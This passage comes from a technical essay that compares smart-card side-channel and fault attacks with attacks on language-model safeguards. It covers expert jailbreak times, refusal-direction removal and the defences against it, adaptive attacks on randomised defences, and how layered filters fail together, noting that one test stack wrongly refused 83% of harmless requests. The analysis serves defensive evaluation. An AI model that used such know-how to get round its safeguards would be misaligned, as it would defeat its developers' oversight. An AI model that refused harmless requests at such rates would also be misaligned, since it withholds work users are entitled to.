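where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance that comes from the secret-dependent value divided by the variance of the noise. On the AES card that Kocher and colleagues attacked, the two averages were 5 units apart and the readings had a spread of about 10. That makes the ratio 2.5² / 10² = 0.0625, and a reading carries at most 0.044 bits. To find a key byte reliably from that bit at that moment, an attacker needs at least 8 / 0.044, or some 180 traces. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000.

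De Chérisey and colleagues checked their theory on recordings, or traces, from a public contest to break a chip running DES. For each of the eight table lookups in the first round, they measured the signal-to-noise ratio and predicted how many traces an attack would need to succeed 99% of the time. The predictions ranged from 107 to 243. An ordinary attack, repeated 100 times, needed between 190 and 450, or 1.2 to 2.3 times the prediction.

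These predictions came from a formula that the researchers fitted to simulations. The proven bound is looser. For the first lookup, it gives a minimum of about 60 traces, while the fitted formula gives 112 and the attack took 230. An older bound was far looser still. In one very noisy case, it gave a minimum of 4 traces, while the fitted formula gave 1.3 million and the best possible attack took 1.5 million.

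Such results are useful to certification laboratories, because testing a well-protected chip directly takes a long time. *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks* (Béguinot and Rioul, 2025) gives similar bounds as formulas that laboratories can compute quickly.

### Learning a secret and getting an answer

The calculation works for chips because the key stays the same while the attacker collects traces, and the attack succeeds once the attacker learns the key. Extracting a system prompt is fairly similar, since the hidden text stays the same between queries. For a long secret like that, the published bound is true but much too low. For a 1,000-bit text, the correct minimum for a 1% error would be about 989 / I, compared with 6.64 / I. But Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much information replies gave about whether an attack had succeeded, not about the hidden text.

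A jailbreak has no such secret. The attacker wants the model to produce something, and knowing about the model is useful only if it helps with that. An attacker might learn for certain that a model refuses a request however it is worded and still not get an answer, or might get the answer from a badly protected model on the first attempt without learning why it worked.

The jailbreak results are also hard to interpret. A program labelled each reply harmful or harmless from its text, so strictly speaking, probabilities or reasoning can't add information about the label once the text is known. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that these added about half a bit per query. The estimates came from a neural network trained to connect replies with labels, a method that tends to give too low a figure. Perhaps the labels were easier for the network to predict when it also had the probabilities or reasoning.

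Differences in success rate could also produce part of the slope without any leak. The uncertainty about the label is 0.011 bits if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and 0.081 bits if one in 100 does. The second attack needs a tenth as many queries and has about seven times as much "information" per query, just because it works more often.

The drop from a thousand queries to a few dozen was counted directly, so it doesn't depend on any of this theory. It fits the idea that feedback on a failed attempt helps an attacker choose the next one. But the experiment doesn't show that jailbreaks follow the same law as key extraction.

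### Side channels on AI services

AI services also have literal side channels, but these mostly threaten users. In February 2026, Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collected three papers in which an eavesdropper watches encrypted traffic between a user and a model. Encryption hides the words but not the timing or size of the data packets.

One paper reports that timing alone revealed the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or programming, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, timing was enough to tell certain messages apart or identify the language the user was writing in. Another paper tested how accurately an eavesdropper could identify which of 50 known questions a user had asked, where guessing would score 2%. Depending on the shortcut the service used to speed up its model, accuracy was between 78% and 100% with fairly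 predictable replies, and between 24% and nearly 100% with more random ones.

The third paper covered 28 models. For many of them, an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, without a single false alarm. The researchers tried three defences, including padding the packets with random data, and none gave complete protection.

These findings are serious for anyone who discusses private matters with a chatbot on a network that someone else monitors. They do little for a person who wants a harmful answer, because that person is the user and can already read the conversation. Stealing the key from Brumley and Boneh's server defeated its encryption, but these three papers describe nothing comparable that would defeat a model's safeguards.

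Other side channels reveal the model's design. Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reviews them on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. Attackers who share a cloud machine with a neural network have recovered its architecture, meaning the type and order of its layers, from traces such as memory access patterns. Attackers with physical access to a small device have also recovered the weights of simple networks. But no existing side channel can reliably recover the billions of weights in a large language model, and Rakin thinks complete recovery may be too ambitious a goal. He suggests attackers could instead gather coarse facts about the weights and use them to train an imitation of the model. An attacker can't tell from a closed model's architecture where or how the model represents refusal, because that depends on the weights.

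### How long experts need

The most direct measure of a closed model's safeguards is how long skilled people take to defeat them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published several of these times. Its testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across a range of harmful requests.

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required to defeat their safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. Davies, who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, added that the team had succeeded against every system it tested. The time also depended on the subject, with about 5 hours needed to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get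 other harmful content, presumably because companies had put more work into preventing biological misuse.

More capable models weren't much harder to break. In Davies's data, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. He attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering work on the safeguards.

The latest published figure in hours seems to be from spring 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That model was probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied for the test.

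OpenAI has since changed its safeguards, so the six-hour figure may be out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-5.6 gained probes that detect cyber abuse. The later Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The six-hour and 1,000-hour figures are hard to compare because the testers, their tools and the definition of success all differed.

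Prices vary just as widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 but broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300.

Most of these times are short by the standards of smart cards. The improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours would add at most 3 of the 31 points needed for the top band on ENISA's scale.

Expert hours also count only the time spent finding an attack, not the time spent using it. They are becoming a less complete measure as the search for attacks is automated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that it had an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

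Neither these hours nor the tests on open-weight models compare attackers with different knowledge, so both are limited as evidence of how much knowing a model's internals helps.

### Does knowledge of open models carry over?

An attacker who can't look inside a closed model can practise on an open-weight one, much as Roche practised on a programmable card before he attacked the YubiKey. Some evidence suggests that this works. Kaneko and Baldwin cite 2023 work by Zou and colleagues on attacks that transfer from one model to another. In September 2026, a guest on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that testers had found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on frontier systems. Neither source shows how often such attempts fail, which an attacker would need to know to judge how much work this saves.

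In these cases, a piece of text carries over from one model to another. A refusal direction found in one model wouldn't carry over in the same way, because another model has different weights and represents refusal with different numbers. Roche had an easier task because his two devices contained the same flaw.

A practice model also lacks the safeguards that the owner runs separately. When a researcher said he had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that overcoming the model's refusals leaves its most important safeguards running, because they are separate from the model. It added that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its first point follows from how the system is built.

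Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a model's internals, because the open models also generally came without filters and may have had less refusal training. Researchers would have to test the same model with the same safeguards, with and without access to the weights, to find out how much of the difference comes from that access.

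## Can masking or noise protect a safeguard?

A card maker can't stop attackers from measuring a card they own, so most countermeasures against power analysis try to make the measurements less useful. Some add noise to hide the signal. Masking goes further by splitting the secret value into random pieces, so the chip never handles the value itself.

Language models have defences that look similar to the chip countermeasures. Developers have tried altering requests at random, hiding details of the output and spreading refusal over more of the network. The chip countermeasures work only under certain conditions, so it matters which of those conditions a neural network can meet.

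### Noise in chips

In differential power analysis, the attacker sorts traces into two piles by a predicted bit and looks for a gap between the averages. Let *d* be the true gap, *s* the spread of the readings within a pile, and *N* the total number of traces, half of them in each pile. Averaging *N*/2 readings divides their variance by *N*/2, so each average has a variance of 2*s*²/*N*, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4*s*²/*N*. Chance alone therefore produces gaps of about 2*s*/√*N*. If the attacker wants the true gap to be *z* times as large as that, then *d* = *z* × 2*s*/√*N*, which gives

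*N* = (2*zs*/*d*)²

On the AES card that Kocher and colleagues attacked, *d* was 5 and *s* was about 10.2, averaged over the two piles. With *z* = 4, a gap that chance would produce about once in 16,000 tests, the attacker needs

(2 × 4 × 10.2 / 5)² ≈ 270

traces. Doubling the noise quadruples this to about 1,070.

Testing laboratories record a fixed number of traces, use the same formula to calculate *z*, and treat a value above 4.5 as evidence of a leak. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as common practice. A low value doesn't prove that a device is safe, because *z* grows with the square root of the number of traces.

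A designer can add circuits that draw a random amount of power, or balance the existing ones so that they draw nearly the same power whatever the data. Balancing makes *d* smaller, and halving *d* has the same effect as doubling *s*. But to make an attacker record a million traces from this card, the designer would need a spread of 625 units, about 60 times the card's own noise. Attackers can also filter out noise whose frequency differs from the signal's. Balancing is difficult because a chip's power use depends on details such as how the wires run, which designers can't fully control.

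Random delays are less effective than added power noise. Suppose a chip waits a random time before the table lookup, so that the lookup is equally likely to happen at any of ten moments. At each moment only a tenth of the traces contain the signal, and the gap falls from 5 to 0.5. An attacker who looked at one moment would need 100 times as many traces, or about 27,000. But the attacker can add up the readings from all ten moments. This restores the full gap of 5, while the noise grows only by a factor of √10, so about 2,700 traces are enough. Kocher and colleagues give the general rule: cutting the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of *k* with power noise multiplies the traces by *k*², but making the moment *k* times harder to predict multiplies them only by about *k*. (They use the ratio of the sizes of signal and noise here, not of their variances.)

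Dummy operations, which the chip performs only to confuse an attacker, have a similar effect. But their power pattern may be recognisable, and the attacker can then cut them out of the traces. If the attacker can line up the delayed traces by a common feature, the delays also lose most of their benefit.

Collecting more traces may not take the attacker much longer. Kocher and colleagues recorded 65,536 AES encryptions on one fast chip in a few seconds by having it encrypt a megabyte of data in one go. Recording the same number one at a time took over an hour.

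For this reason they recommend limiting how often a device uses each key. For example, a device might have a 256-bit key and destroy it after ten operations. Even if every operation leaked 6.4 bits, the attacker would learn at most 64 bits, leaving 192 unknown. To keep working, a device can instead replace its key after each operation with a scrambled version, so that partial information about the old key doesn't help the attacker find the new one. Without such limits, a leak of a billionth of a bit per operation can be enough to break a device.

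### Splitting a secret into shares

In 1999 two groups proposed a different approach, in which no single measurement is related to the secret. One was Suresh Chari's group at IBM, which later introduced template attacks. The other was Goubin and Patarin, who worked for the smart-card maker Bull and described the approach in *DES and Differential Power Analysis* (1999).

To mask a secret bit *b*, the chip draws a random bit *r* and stores two shares, *r* and *b* ⊕ *r*. There are four equally likely cases if *b* is itself random:

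| Secret bit *b* | Share *r* | Share *b* ⊕ *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shares *r* and *b* ⊕ *r* are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of *b*, so someone who sees only one of them learns nothing about *b*. Seeing both reveals *b*, because the shares are equal when *b* is 0 and different when it is 1.

If an attacker sorts traces from a masked chip by the predicted value of *b*, the groups have equal averages both when the chip handles *r* and when it handles *b* ⊕ *r*. The attacker has to combine the readings from both moments within each trace and check whether they tend to be high or low together.

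The extra cost is easy to estimate. Suppose each share leaks as much as the unmasked bit did on the AES card, so that every reading is on average 2.5 units above or below the overall mean. The attacker subtracts the mean from the two readings and multiplies the results. Without noise, the product would be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 if the shares were equal and −6.25 if they differed, a gap of 12.5. But the attacker has also multiplied the noise, and the products have a spread of about 110. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

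(2 × 4 × 110 / 12.5)² ≈ 5,000

traces, compared with 270 for the unmasked bit.

More shares make the product noisier still. If the chip splits the bit into *n* shares, the same test needs

*N* = *z*² × [(1 + 4*s*²/*d*²)^*n* − 1]

traces, which for *n* = 1 is the original formula. The next table uses *z* = 4 and three levels of noise.

| Number of shares | A tenth of the card's noise | The card's noise | Twice the card's noise |
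|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 3 | 270 | 1,070 |
| 2 | 6 | 5,000 | 73,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 88,000 | 4.9 million |
| 4 | 14 | 1.6 million | 330 million |

(The formula is only a rough guide for the very small numbers on the left.)

Each additional share multiplies the attacker's work by about 18 at the card's own noise level, but adds only a few traces when the noise is a tenth as large. Masking amplifies existing noise, so without any noise an attacker can read all the shares from one trace and combine them.

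These figures assume that the attacker knows when the chip handles each share. A trace with 100,000 recorded moments contains about 5 billion pairs, and an attacker who doesn't know the right pair may have to search a large part of them. On an unprotected chip, there are only 100,000 moments to test. Knowledge of the design is therefore more useful against a masked chip than against an unprotected one.

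### When masking works

Chari and colleagues proved in 1999 that the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. Duc, Faust and Standaert explain in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete* that this result covered one type of attack, single-bit differential power analysis, and that later proofs extended it to much more general kinds of leakage. All of these proofs depend on conditions that a real chip may not meet.

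The chip must pick a new random *r* for every encryption. If it reused the same *r*, the share *b* ⊕ *r* would always equal *b* or always be its opposite. Ordinary power analysis would then find the same gap as before, possibly with the opposite sign.

The shares must also leak independently, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a program stores *r* in a memory cell and then overwrites it with *b* ⊕ *r*. On many chips the power use depends on whether the stored bit changes, and it changes exactly when

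*r* ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *r*) = *b*

is 1. The chip leaks the secret even though it never stores it. In hardware the usual trouble is glitches, which are brief wrong values that appear in a circuit when some signals arrive before others. A glitch can combine two shares for an instant. According to Duc and colleagues, experiments often find small or even large departures from independence, though a chip with a slight dependence may still be harder to attack than one without masking.

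The third condition is enough noise in the reading of each share, for the reason the left-hand column of the table shows.

The chip also has to calculate without ever recombining the shares. Exclusive-or is easy, because the chip can process each share separately. Table lookups are harder. For DES, Goubin and Patarin replaced each lookup table with two larger ones that take both shares as input and return two new shares. The original eight tables need only 256 bytes, but the new ones occupied 32 kilobytes, which was too much for the smart cards of the time. They then found a version that fits into 512 bytes. The overhead also grows with the number of shares. *Double Strike* (2026) describes it as quadratic, so doubling the shares roughly quadruples it.

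### Masked hardware for neural networks

Engineers have applied masking to neural networks to protect the weights of models that run on devices other people control, such as cameras or cars. In *BoMaNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) built what they describe as the first fully masked design, on a programmable chip.

The network recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, three layers of 1,010 units, and ten outputs. Each of its roughly 2.8 million weights is either +1 or −1, so it can be stored in one bit. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the circuit down to the individual gates, but not the weights. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, with the weights as the key.

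The chip splits the values it works with into two shares and draws new random bits as it computes. An earlier design left part of the calculation unmasked because its masking method for addition leaked the sign of the result. Dubey and colleagues avoided this by breaking every addition into operations on single bits. They also added small storage elements that make signals arrive at the same time, to prevent glitches from combining shares.

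The masked chip took 3.5% longer than the unmasked one and needed 5.9 times the area. A standard leakage test with 2 million traces found no leaks. By the formula, a test of that size would normally detect a gap of 0.6% of the noise, and the gap on the AES card was 49% of the noise. The test checked only for leaks from one share at a time, so it doesn't show how many traces an attacker would need if they combined both shares.

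This is masking in the full sense, because the randomness is fresh, the designers took steps to keep the leaks independent, and the chip's electrical noise is real. But a large language model would be much harder to mask. It has billions of weights instead of 2.8 million, and each weight usually has several bits, so every multiplication would take far more masked operations. Nearly six times the circuit area may be acceptable in a small military device, but it would be extremely expensive in a data centre.

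*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) points out differences between ciphers and neural networks that may help the defender even without masking. A cipher's key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a network's parameters leak differently from layer to layer. Scheduling on a busy processor also adds unintended noise. But makers of deep learning hardware have mostly aimed for speed, and new types of chip reach the market before anyone fully understands what they leak.

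Kurian and colleagues looked for a defence with less overhead that would work on a chip already on sale, Google's Edge TPU, which runs neural networks on small devices. They trained several versions of each layer's weights that do the same job with different numbers, and had the device choose among them at random each time it runs. Three versions of each of ten layers would give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. For some layers, the Edge TPU's software doesn't allow weights to change while the model is running. For those layers, the device computes every version in random order and keeps only one result, so the others serve as dummy operations.

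The method brought the leakage score below 4.5 in most of one network and changed its accuracy by less than 1%. However, it is a form of noise that increases the spread of the readings without changing the average signal, so an attacker can compensate with more traces. Each version is also a complete, working layer, unlike a share of a secret, which is meaningless by itself.

Masked hardware would protect a safeguard only indirectly, by making it harder to steal a closed model's weights from a device. Anyone who gets those weights can remove the model's refusals, as they could with an open-weight model. Masking does nothing to stop a person from getting a harmful answer by prompting the model, since a masked network gives the same answers as an unmasked one. It also doesn't help an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

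### Secret-shared requests

Masking can also hide a request from the companies that process it. In secret-shared computation, a user splits the input into random shares and sends them to two servers with different operators. Neither server can read the request, but together they can run the model on it.

Suppose a user wants to multiply a secret 5 by a public weight of 3, with all arithmetic mod 16. The user splits 5 into 14 and 7, which add up to 21, or 5 mod 16, and sends one to each of two servers, so each server sees only a random number. One server calculates 3 × 14 = 42, or 10 mod 16, and the other calculates 3 × 7 = 21, or 5 mod 16. The user adds the two results and gets 15, which is 3 × 5.

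Some steps in a language model can't be done share by share. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) handles these by adding a random mask to the secret value and letting both servers see the sum. With a secret value of 5 and a mask of 14, they see 19 mod 16, or 3. Any secret value could have produced a 3 with a suitable mask, so the servers learn nothing about the secret value from the sum. They then finish the step with random material prepared in advance. The system ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best earlier system of its kind, with the same accuracy.

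Reusing a mask would reveal information. If 5 and 9 both get the mask 14, the servers see 3 and 7, which differ by 4, just as the secrets do. Ma and colleagues therefore use a new mask for every value in the calculation and never reuse one.

The fresh-randomness condition holds here by design. Independence rests on the assumption that the two operators don't pool what they see. Noise is unnecessary because each server can read its own share perfectly but has no access to the other.

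In this system the weights are normally public and the user's request is secret, which is the reverse of what a safeguard needs. The operator can't run an ordinary filter on requests it can't read. In principle the servers could run the filter inside the shared calculation and reveal only the result, though this would take more computing. The method can also work with secret-shared weights, so a thief who broke into one server would get only random numbers. This could help keep a closed model's weights secret, but users could still try to prompt the model into giving a harmful answer.

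### Spreading refusal through the network

The neural defence that looks most like masking spreads refusal over many parts of a model. If tampering with one direction or a few units is enough to stop a model from refusing, developers can try to train it so that refusal doesn't depend on that direction or those units.

One way to protect a safeguard is to vary the model's refusals. Standard training tends to produce short, direct ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that training models on extended refusals made them substantially more robust to attacks on a refusal direction, across several architectures and sizes. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) offers a possible reason. Models that had learned to begin their refusals in more varied ways tended to have a higher "stable rank", a measure of how evenly a set of changes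 is spread over different directions.

The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of the changes in each independent direction, divided by the largest square. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give 102/100 = 1.02, so nearly all the change is along one direction. Strengths of 6, 6 and 6 give 108/36 = 3. Removing a single direction did less to stop refusals in models with a higher stable rank. The evidence includes controlled training experiments and comparisons of existing models, but the paper's title is limited to the claim that varied refusals "can" have this effect.

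*NeuronGuard* (2026) forces the spreading more directly. The method finds the units most important for refusal, sets them to zero and trains the model to refuse without them. As other units take over, it sets them to zero too, so that refusal involves more and more of the network. Another part of the training keeps the model's answers normal while those units are off, so that the model doesn't merely learn to produce the first word of a refusal.

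*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) uses a similar idea, but its training method disables a random selection of other units along with the dominant refusal units. This makes refusal less likely to become concentrated in another small group. According to the paper, earlier defences that strengthened the existing refusal units left them easy to identify.

All of this resembles masking in that an attacker has to deal with several parts instead of one. But the randomness enters only during training, after which the weights are fixed and everyone who downloads the model gets the same ones. Knowing *r* for one encryption on a masked chip doesn't help an attacker with the next, whereas anything one person learns about the layout of refusal in an open-weight model remains true of every copy. Developers could add a program that rearranges the model at random each time it runs, but users could switch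 that program off.

The parts aren't independent either, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that different kinds of refusal share a core. A single part can also be informative by itself, whereas with masking, four shares out of five reveal nothing. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found sets of up to five independent directions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Every direction in such a set affects refusal by itself, and so does any mixture that adds them together.

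Finally, the measurements have no noise, because a person who runs an open-weight model can read its activations exactly, much as attackers on white-box cryptography read a program's memory. Activations still vary between requests, but the person can repeat any request and get the same numbers. None of the three conditions holds, so the theorem about exponential growth gives no reason to expect that spreading refusal over twice as many directions would square the attacker's work. If the attacker can examine each direction separately, doubling the number of directions may only double the work.

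A defence that helps a model withstand the removal of one direction makes that method of tampering harder, and may make tampering harder in general for less skilled people. But an attacker can still retrain the model.

### Random inputs and coarser outputs

The owner of a closed model can add noise that users can't remove. For instance, a service might make several copies of each request, change a few characters in each at random, and refuse if the model refuses most of the copies. Some jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so small changes can disrupt them while leaving an ordinary question understandable.

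Here the service draws fresh randomness each time, and the noise is real because the user sees only the result. But there are no shares to multiply the attacker's work. Suppose a jailbreak works half of the time and the random changes reduce this to 5%. The attacker then needs 20 attempts on average instead of 2. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within 60 attempts is about 95%.

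Noise also helps the defender less here than on a chip, because an attacker who wants a harmful answer needs only one lucky result, while an attacker who wants a key has to separate a signal from the noise. That may be why attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment took more queries when the models' replies were less random. Repeating a request will eventually work if the model complies 5% of the time, but not if the model always gives its most likely answer.

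Coarser outputs, such as text without the probabilities behind it, work by hiding the signal. The trace-count formula gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model would comply with one request 1% of the time or with another 2% of the time. If the service showed these probabilities, two queries would be enough. If it shows only whether the model complied, the gap *d* is 0.01 and the spread *s* is about 0.12. With *z* = 4 the comparison takes

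(2 × 4 × 0.1215 / 0.01)² ≈ 9,400

queries. That is a large increase, but still a finite one. Kocher and colleagues make the same point about cheap oscilloscopes with the example of a biased coin. Each toss shows only heads or tails, yet with enough tosses anyone can measure the bias as precisely as they like.

Both measures therefore work better when the owner allows fewer attempts, just as noise in a chip works best when the use of each key is also limited. Neither measure works with an open-weight model, because the user can turn off the random changes and read the exact probabilities.

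Image-recognition researchers learned to distrust random defences some years before chatbots became popular. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes using the network's gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Many proposed defences made the gradient random, misleading or impossible to calculate. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on this effect. Against attacks that accounted for it, six of the seven failed completely and one failed in part. The defences had made weaknesses harder to find with standard tools but had not removed them.

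Later evaluations of language models, including Hossain and colleagues' 2026 tests of open-weight models, had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

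A chip designer who uses masking can cite a proof that covers every way of analysing the traces, provided its conditions hold, and can test those conditions on the actual chip. Most of the defences in these evaluations had only been shown to withstand particular attacks. To find out how much protection a randomised defence gives, a developer should at least tell the testers how it works and let them repeat each attempt as often as a real attacker could.

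## Does redundancy protect a safeguard?

Masking and noise protect a chip against an attacker who measures it. They do much less against one who makes it miscalculate, as in the attack that recovers an RSA key from a single wrong signature. The usual defence against faults is redundancy, where the chip repeats or checks its work and gives no answer if something doesn't match. AI developers put several safeguards around a model for a similar reason, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

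### Checking for faults

The simplest check is to compute everything twice and compare the results. In the toy RSA example, with *N* = 143, *e* = 7 and the message 5, the correct signature was 125, and a fault changed it to 48, which revealed the factor 11. If a chip signs twice and this fault occurs only once, it gets 48 and 125. The results differ, so it releases neither.

Comparing two runs fails if the same fault happens in both. Both runs then give 48, the results match, and the chip releases the faulty signature. If a fault turns a byte into a random wrong value, there are 255 possibilities, so two faults match about once in 255 attempts. An attacker with equipment precise enough to cause the same error every time needs only one attempt. That precision may not be necessary, because a fault that damages a stored number used in both runs, such as one of the primes, can spoil both results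 in the same way.

Verifying the signature is a better check than signing twice. The chip raises 48 to the power 7 mod 143, gets 126 instead of 5, and withholds the signature, however often the fault was repeated. This works because verifying is a different calculation from signing. It also adds only about 2% to the work, compared with 100% for signing twice. The usual value of *e* is 65,537, or 2^16 + 1, so verifying takes 16 squarings and one multiplication, while signing with a 2,048-bit key takes the equivalent of about 770 multiplications, even with the Chinese remainder speed-up. For AES, a chip can decrypt its own output and compare the result with the original message, which roughly doubles the work but uses different steps the second time.

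An attacker may then aim a second fault at the check, so that the chip skips it. Even a working check can reveal the secret key. To hide the key from power analysis, some chips multiply at every digit of the secret exponent and discard the result when the digit is 0. If an attacker disturbs one of these multiplications and the chip still outputs a correct signature, the chip must have discarded the result, so the digit is 0. If the chip withholds the signature, the digit is 1. The attacker can thus learn the key one digit at a time without ever seeing a faulty signature, unless the chip counts the failures and locks itself after a few.

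### Layers around a model

Running the same filter twice on the same request adds little protection, because the filter will normally make the same mistake again. Developers therefore combine different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists refusal training, probes that can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it, scans that block unsafe output in certain conversations, and automated searches for suspicious patterns across conversations.

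Suppose that two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, they both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the figure is 5%, and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

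*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two layers that miss 5% each, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0475*ρ*.

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that get past both layers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 |
| 0.1 | 73 |
| 0.4 | 215 |
| 0.7 | 358 |
| 1 (identical) | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number. The assumption of independence matters far more with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

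Layers can be correlated without having anything in common, simply because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Say that nine attacks in ten are crude and each layer misses 1% of them, while the tenth is subtle and each layer misses 41%. Each layer still misses 5% overall. But even if the layers are independent within each group, together they miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.017

or 1.7%, almost seven times the 0.25% that multiplying the overall rates would suggest.

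### How far real layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether safeguards fail independently when they check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their failures were independent, but 5.2% got past both, which is a correlation of a little over 0.4.

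Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers, by asking how many layers with the same average miss rate would let through as much if their failures were independent. For the two judges, the answer is

log 0.052 / log 0.105 ≈ 1.3

so the second judge was worth about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together were worth about two full layers.

A layer's performance on its own did not reliably predict how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

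Fixed rules may fail independently of a language model and still be easy to avoid. Yang's rules were tested without an attacker, and even then they missed 53% of a set of cases from outside their usual domain. Someone who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them applies.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers of defence around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model from 2023, and tested them with attackers who adapted to each defence. The strongest layer by far was a separate model trained to classify requests and answers, which let through 3% of attacks. All seven layers together let through 2%, so the other six added almost nothing measurable. Without the classifier, those six let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The results of attacking each layer separately had suggested that the six together would let through only 47%, so combining them achieved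 less than half of the expected improvement.

The strong layer's own figure also depended on the attacker. Against a second kind of attack, it let through 19%.

Much of the overlap came from the requests rather than the defences. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation between the other layers fell by 71%. Yang's estimates of the same effect range from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and what he counted as a miss. If difficulty is the main cause of the overlap, choosing layers that work in different ways will help less than developers hope.

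Layers that err independently also wrongly refuse more harmless requests than layers that make the same mistakes. If two layers each refuse 5% of harmless requests, together they refuse 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if their errors coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, while the bare model refused 8% of the same set. A refusal rate of 83% is too high for a commercial product. Commercial stacks refuse far fewer harmless requests in ordinary traffic, but their owners face the same trade-off between blocking harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

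Developers publish little about joint failures. OpenAI calls its safeguard system for GPT-5.6 "more than the sum of its parts", but the jailbreak test in its system card runs the model without the full set of production safeguards, so it measures only one layer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, and that the best models refuse over 90% by combining safeguards inside and outside the model. A combined score is closer to what an attacker faces, but it can't show whether the layers miss the same prompts. To find that out, testers have to record each layer's result on every attack, as Yang did.

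Attackers may also be able to defeat layers one at a time. Suppose an attempt has a 1-in-20 chance of passing each of two independent layers. An attacker who sees only overall success or failure needs about 400 attempts. One who can tell which layer blocked an attempt might need only 20 + 20 = 40, because they can get past the first layer and then work on the second, much like recovering a key one byte at a time. Owners can make this harder by giving the same reply, after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the request.

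A hostile user of an open-weight model can remove all the safeguards outside the weights at once, however independent they are, leaving only those built into the weights.

### Spare capacity inside the network

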